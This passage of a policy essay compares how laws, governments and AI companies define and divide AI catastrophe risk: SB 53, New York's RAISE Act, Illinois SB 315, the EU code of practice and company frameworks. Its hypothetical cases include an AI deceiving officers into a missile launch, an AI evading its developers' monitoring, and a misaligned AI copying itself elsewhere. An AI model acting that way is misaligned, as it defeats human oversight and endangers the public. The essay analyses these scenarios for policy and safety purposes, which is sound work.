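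According to the essay, only an AI with almost complete control over science could remove this danger while knowledge kept advancing. The period of high biological risk would be shortest if such an AI arrived soon after the first AIs able to speed up biological research, but people would then have the least time to learn how to control it.

The essay concedes that biology in 2036 with AI might be no more dangerous than in 2126 without it. If people will gain the dangerous knowledge anyway, faster AI brings the danger forward, but it raises the total danger only if a century of progress is harder to manage when it happens faster. One commenter objected that AI could also help people manage the danger faster. In computer security, a company can let defenders use a powerful new model to find and repair flaws before attackers get it, as the commenter thought had happened with Anthropic's Mythos.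 Another commenter agreed about computer security but feared that defenders have no such advantage in biology, where they may have to protect the whole living world.

A third commenter said the choice between faster and slower AI was too simple, because developers could steer AI towards defensive work such as watching for outbreaks. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals includes a project of this kind, which would use AI to find and fix weaknesses in DNA screening. Someone could support that project without wanting AI in general to arrive sooner.

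To see how the label affects each side's sum, suppose that people who use AI to design pathogens add 2 points of risk that would not exist without AI, bringing the worked table's total to 12. Suppose also that the other risks are spread evenly over the century and that a safe superintelligence would end them. A ten-year delay would then expose people to a tenth of the other risks, so it is worthwhile if ten more years of safety research would cut AI risk by more than that.

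| How the 12 points are divided | AI | Other risks | Cut in AI risk needed to justify the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything AI makes possible counts as AI risk | 8 | 4 | 5% |
| By agent | 6 | 6 | 10% |
| By means | 2 | 10 | 50% |

Someone who classifies catastrophes by the means used will find it very hard to justify delaying AI. But 6 of the 10 points under "other risks" in that row exist only because of AI, so they can't be a reason to build it sooner. The top row gives the right figures for a delay that also holds back every AI able to help design a pathogen.

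A more realistic delay would stop work on superintelligence but leave today's models in use. Murderers could keep using those models during the delay, so it wouldn't prevent their attacks. The 2 points therefore belong with the other risks, as in the middle row. The same reasoning would apply no matter who released the virus.

Safeguards could reduce that harm from waiting. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI and epidemics expected safeguards on AI models and DNA screening together to bring the risk back close to its original level. If these measures removed nearly all of the 2 points, a cut in AI risk of about 7%, rather than 10%, would be enough to justify the delay.

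## How do laws, governments and AI companies draw the line?

Legislators who want companies to prepare for AI catastrophes have to define what counts as one. California was the first American state to do this for the most powerful models. Its law, SB 53, covers general-purpose models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. Developers of these models must report serious incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk".

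AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive, gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or its release, will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

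- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is about 16 million times the size threshold, so whether each of the five cases counts depends only on the model's conduct. Some items on the list of conduct are defined by the means used, and others by who acts. Help with a weapon counts because of the type of weapon, while a killing by an unsupervised AI counts whatever means it uses. Mixing the two causes no problem here because a case needs to match only one item and nobody adds the items together.

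The law doesn't cover risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, or from lawful activity of the federal government. It also doesn't define "materially contribute", which seems looser than the but-for test, since help can be material even if the attacker might have managed without it.

### The five cases under SB 53

The table assumes that the AI in each of the first four cases is a large enough model to come under the law.

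| Case | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Yes | The AI kills without human oversight |
| Launch | Probably | The AI evades control, and its deception may amount to murder |
| Pathogen | Yes, if the help was expert-level | The AI helps to create a biological weapon |
| False-alarm | Probably not | The AI makes a mistake but does nothing on the list |
| Rivalry | No | No AI takes part |

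Self-replicating machines aren't on the list of weapons, and a court might doubt that a machine the size of a bacterium is "biological". This doesn't affect the replicator case, because a human who knowingly released the machines would be guilty of murder anyway.

In the launch case, the AI deceives officers into firing the missiles, and criminal law has long treated someone who tricks an innocent person into killing as the killer. If the missiles were American, the developer might argue that the launch was lawful federal activity. That argument looks weak because the risk came from the AI's deception.

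The pathogen case counts even though a person chose to kill. The developer's best defence would be that the murderer could have found much the same design in a scientific journal.

In the false-alarm case, the AI does not help with a weapon, commit anything like murder or evade anyone. If American officers launched, the exclusion for federal activity might also apply. Many early-warning systems would also use specialised software far too small for the law to cover.

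SB 53 therefore covers catastrophes that an AI decides to cause and those in which it gives a person expert help with a weapon. If pathogens that people design with AI add 2 points to the worked table, the law would cover 8 of the 12 points.

Developers must report some incidents even if nobody has died. One is a model deceiving them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. This rule is useful against an AI that could switch weapons, because it applies before the AI has chosen a weapon.

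### When a person acts in between

New York's legislature first tried to write an explicit rule for cases like the murderer with a virus. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), concerned "critical harm" to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled". If a human did the harm, it counted only when three things were true:

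1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
2. The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities.
3. A different design, better security or better safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

An earlier draft from the New York State Senate required only that the developer made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Suppose a company has 100 million users and one of them uses its AI to design a deadly virus. Under the earlier draft, the company's part in the deaths would count if the AI made the attack much easier. Under the version that passed, the company could argue that such an attack was possible but not probable. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the "probable consequence" test as narrower than California's approach.

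The 2025 version was also broader than California's law because it covered critical harm through the "creation or use" of a nuclear weapon and didn't require the model to have given expert help. The false-alarm case could therefore have counted if the AI was a large enough model. The officers would have been the people acting in between, and a launch is arguably a probable consequence of telling them that missiles are on the way.

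New York then adopted California's definition. Its amended RAISE Act replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, then signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

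The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also drops the three-part test. It keeps a clause that lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm, but includes no rule for judging that argument.

The omission matters less because New York won't fine companies for the deaths themselves. It can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones if they fail to publish or report what the act requires, make false statements, or break their own safety plans. Victims can't sue under the act, but they keep any rights they have under other laws. The 2025 version had also banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under such a ban, a developer's ability to release a model could depend on whether the law holds the developer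 responsible for harm from a virus that a murderer used.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law's definitions closely follow those of the other two states. A version of the bill that passed one chamber, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lists the same three kinds of conduct and the same exclusions as SB 53, and also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028.

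| Law | Deaths or serious injuries | Required contribution | Rule if a person acts in between | Who receives incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 | "Materially contribute" | None | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
| New York, 2025 version | 100 or more | "Caused or materially enabled" | Three-part test | Attorney general and homeland security division, within 72 hours |
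| New York, amended | More than 50 | "Materially contribute" | None, but the developer may blame others | New office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | "Materially contribute" | None | Emergency management agency and attorney general, within 72 hours |

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. It would protect developers from liability for critical harms that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that met these conditions would owe nothing in the pathogen case or the replicator case, whether or not either was classed as an AI catastrophe.

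### Europe's four risks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies following the chapter must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
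- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Loss of control differs in kind from the weapons listed with it, because it describes a relationship between people and a machine. An AI that escaped control and then made a virus would fall under both loss of control and biological attack. If an AI broke into a command system and deceived officers into launching missiles, a company could reasonably put the event under all four headings.

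Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, describes the broad types of harm behind the list as "distinct but in some cases overlapping". The chapter also has a separate list of what might give rise to a risk. It includes the ability to help with weapons among a model's capabilities, and misalignment with human intent among its "propensities", or tendencies. A company can therefore record both for the same model, which is close to recording agent and means separately, as in the grid for the five cases.

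Europe's rules for reporting incidents are looser about causation than the American ones. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a company reports a death if its model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to it, or if the company suspects that this is reasonably likely. The company must describe the chain of events and later add an analysis of the root cause. The false-alarm case would meet this test because the AI's mistake led the officers to launch. However, the AI Act exempts systems that are only for military use, so the case would probably not be covered at all.

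Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. An incident that fits several categories gets the earliest deadline. If an AI broke into a power grid and patients died when the electricity failed, the first report would be due within two days. Reporting an incident doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing, so a company can describe its model's part without settling who is to blame.

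### AI on national lists of risks

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 made the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency responsible for coordinating an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. RAND's analysis, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), examined six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

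AI has its own entry, but the first consequence listed there is that AI "amplifies existing catastrophic risks", including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The entry also covers damage to social and economic systems and the possibility that humans lose power. A chart comparing the threats marks unaligned artificial general intelligence separately from AI's effects on existing risks. The pandemic entry includes pathogens from synthetic biology, so the pathogen case fits both entries.

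This would cause double counting if someone added up the probabilities, but Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on them. They considered the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain and reported that estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%.

The label makes more difference in their table of remedies. For pandemics, they suggest developing medical countermeasures faster, preparing the public health response and communicating better. For AI, they suggest ways to prevent a disaster or interrupt one early, such as human oversight and the ability to withdraw a faulty system. They suggest no way to make an AI catastrophe less severe, and mark response and recovery "not applicable" because the pathways are so uncertain.

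An official who classified an AI-made virus only as an AI risk would therefore miss the plan for treating the sick, which is filed under pandemics. The uncertainty that Willis and colleagues describe is real before an attack, when nobody knows which weapon an AI would choose, but the pathway is known once people start dying of a disease.

The British government sorts risks by how quickly they develop. The 2025 edition of its National Risk Register covers acute emergencies such as pandemics and terrorist attacks. A separate Chronic Risks Analysis, published in July 2025, covers slower pressures and includes AI. The chronic list suits AI's gradual effects on jobs or public trust, but the replicator and launch cases would be sudden. Each acute risk has a lead department. The health department leads on pandemics, while the science and technology department handles AI policy. An AI-designed virus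 would give both a reason to act, though the health department would have to run the response.

American states have mostly left cases that involve both AI and another danger to whoever receives reports about AI. In New York that is a new office within the financial regulator, which could be the first to hear that an AI had helped somebody make a virus. In California it is the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass reports to other agencies but doesn't have to. The choice of agency depends more on the type of danger when an incident poses an imminent risk of death. The developer then has 24 hours to tell an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", which for a virus could well include a public health agency.

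### How companies divide their safeguards

AI companies wrote frameworks for dangerous models before any state required them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reached the highest biological threshold if it could either help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole process of making a biological threat with no human involved. The same category therefore covered a person who uses AI to make a pathogen and an AI that makes a virus for its own purposes.

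OpenAI nevertheless divided the safeguards into those against malicious users and those against a misaligned model. The first group included training the model to refuse harmful requests and watching for suspicious accounts, and the second included overseeing what the model does and limiting what it can access.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 set separate thresholds for misuse and for models that might learn to undermine human control. The misuse thresholds covered weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The part on undermining human control was more exploratory, and one suggested safeguard was software that monitors the model's reasoning.

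In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons. It added filters to block harmful answers and tightened security to prevent the model's theft. Its policy at the time dealt with misalignment, where a model pursues goals of its own, under a separate threshold for models that could automate much of AI research. If a model reached that threshold, Anthropic would have to make a written case that it had found and reduced the risks from misalignment.

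These divisions make sense because the safeguards address different threats. A filter that looks for users asking about viruses may miss an AI that sends instructions straight to an automated laboratory. Monitoring an AI for signs of disobedience won't detect one that obediently helps a murderer. Security against theft helps in both cases, since a thief could remove the filters and a misaligned AI might try to send a copy of itself elsewhere.

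The replicator case shows why a company can't rely only on risk categories based on weapons. None of the three frameworks had a threshold for nanotechnology, so the safeguards most likely to stop the AI were the ones against misalignment.

### Rules on the weapon

Some rules govern the weapon or technology and apply whether or not AI is involved. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden left office two months later. The agreement was a political statement with no inspections, so either country could abandon it without breaking a treaty, and the other might not find out.

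Even a perfectly enforced rule of this kind would prevent only part of the danger. It would stop governments from giving an AI the authority to launch, and it might lead them to build systems that an AI couldn't operate by breaking in. But it wouldn't cover an AI that deceives officers, because humans would still make the decision, at least formally. Humans also decide in the false-alarm case, based on a false warning, and in the rivalry case, without any AI.

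DNA screening, which guards against biological weapons, can fail if the attacker, whether a person or an AI, finds a supplier that doesn't screen, owns a machine that makes DNA, or uses a design too unlike any known pathogen for the software to recognise.

The main American rule, a federal framework from 2024, applied only to researchers with government funding. It told them to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. A privately funded buyer planning to kill people could still use a supplier that didn't screen. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

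The table compares these rules with the two kinds of safeguards on AI, assuming that each works as intended.

| Case | Safeguards against misuse | Control of misaligned AI | Human control of launch | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | No | Yes | No | Only if the AI needs to order DNA |
| Launch | No | Yes | Only if the AI isn't relying on deception | No |
| Pathogen | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the murderer has to order DNA |
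| False-alarm | No | No | No | No |
| Rivalry | No | No | No | No |

Control of misaligned AI is the only measure that stops two of the cases outright, though it is also the hardest to achieve.

Nothing in the table would prevent the false-alarm or rivalry case. Longer warning times and better hotlines might, but these are ordinary measures against nuclear war, and a government could leave them out of its AI policy without anyone noticing.

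### Gaps and duplicated rules

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, and the Future of Life Institute held workshops with more than 300 participants on AI and biosecurity, cyberattacks, nuclear risk and military use. According to the federation's *Converging Risks* (2026), a common theme was that AI risk "does not sit within any single domain or threat actor". The report's first recommendation to policymakers is to ask whether a proposal treats humans, humans working with AI, or AI itself as the actor.

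For example, vetting users would be a sensible response to the pathogen case but nearly useless against the launch case, though supporters of vetting might describe both as AI risk.

The report analyses risk with a formula that is common in national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat means the people or systems that might do harm, with their intentions and abilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means the damage. If the three are independent, halving any one of them halves the risk. But the Federation of American Scientists warns that threat and vulnerability may be hard to separate when an AI is very capable, because weak oversight can produce an AI that is itself a threat. If better oversight halves both the chance that an AI turns against people and the chance that it then succeeds, the risk falls by three-quarters,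 but an agency that counted only the reduction in vulnerability would report a fall of half.

When several offices are responsible for an event, it can go unhandled because each assumes that another is dealing with it. A health department might leave AI-made viruses to the AI regulator, which might leave them to the companies. The same event can also fall under too many rules. A developer whose AI helped someone make a virus might have to report to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, with deadlines ranging from a few days to 15 days. New York's duties explicitly add to those under any other law.

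Duplicate reports waste some staff time, but the American laws already partly address this. Each state lets its officials accept reports that meet an equivalent federal standard, if there is one. Illinois would also expect that standard to include independent audits.

Duplicated safeguards can be worth having. Suppose that safeguards on AI models stop 60% of attempts to make a pathogen with AI, and that DNA screening stops half of the rest, so 20% get through. If a government abolished screening as redundant, 40% would get through. Having both helps less if they tend to fail against the same people, such as skilled virologists with their own equipment.

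Gaps therefore look more dangerous than duplication, at least for catastrophes on this scale. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American experts to find the most promising of these rules, and reports that it is still uncertain how well any of them work.

A single agency for everything involving AI would close some gaps, but it would need its own virologists and nuclear specialists and might still miss a war set off by an old radar. The Federation of American Scientists instead recommends that existing agencies gain technical expertise, trusted contacts with AI developers and ways to coordinate across fields. Its companion guide, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), likewise describes AI as worsening existing risks, including the spread of biological and nuclear weapons.

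Coordination can also fail, because an agency may agree to consult others without giving anyone the duty to act. Governments could avoid this by dividing the work by task. The AI regulator could be responsible for safeguards on models, the health department for screening and vaccines, and the defence ministry for warning systems, with each required to share what it learns. They could then start work on a virus designed by an AI without first deciding whether it was an AI risk or a biological risk.
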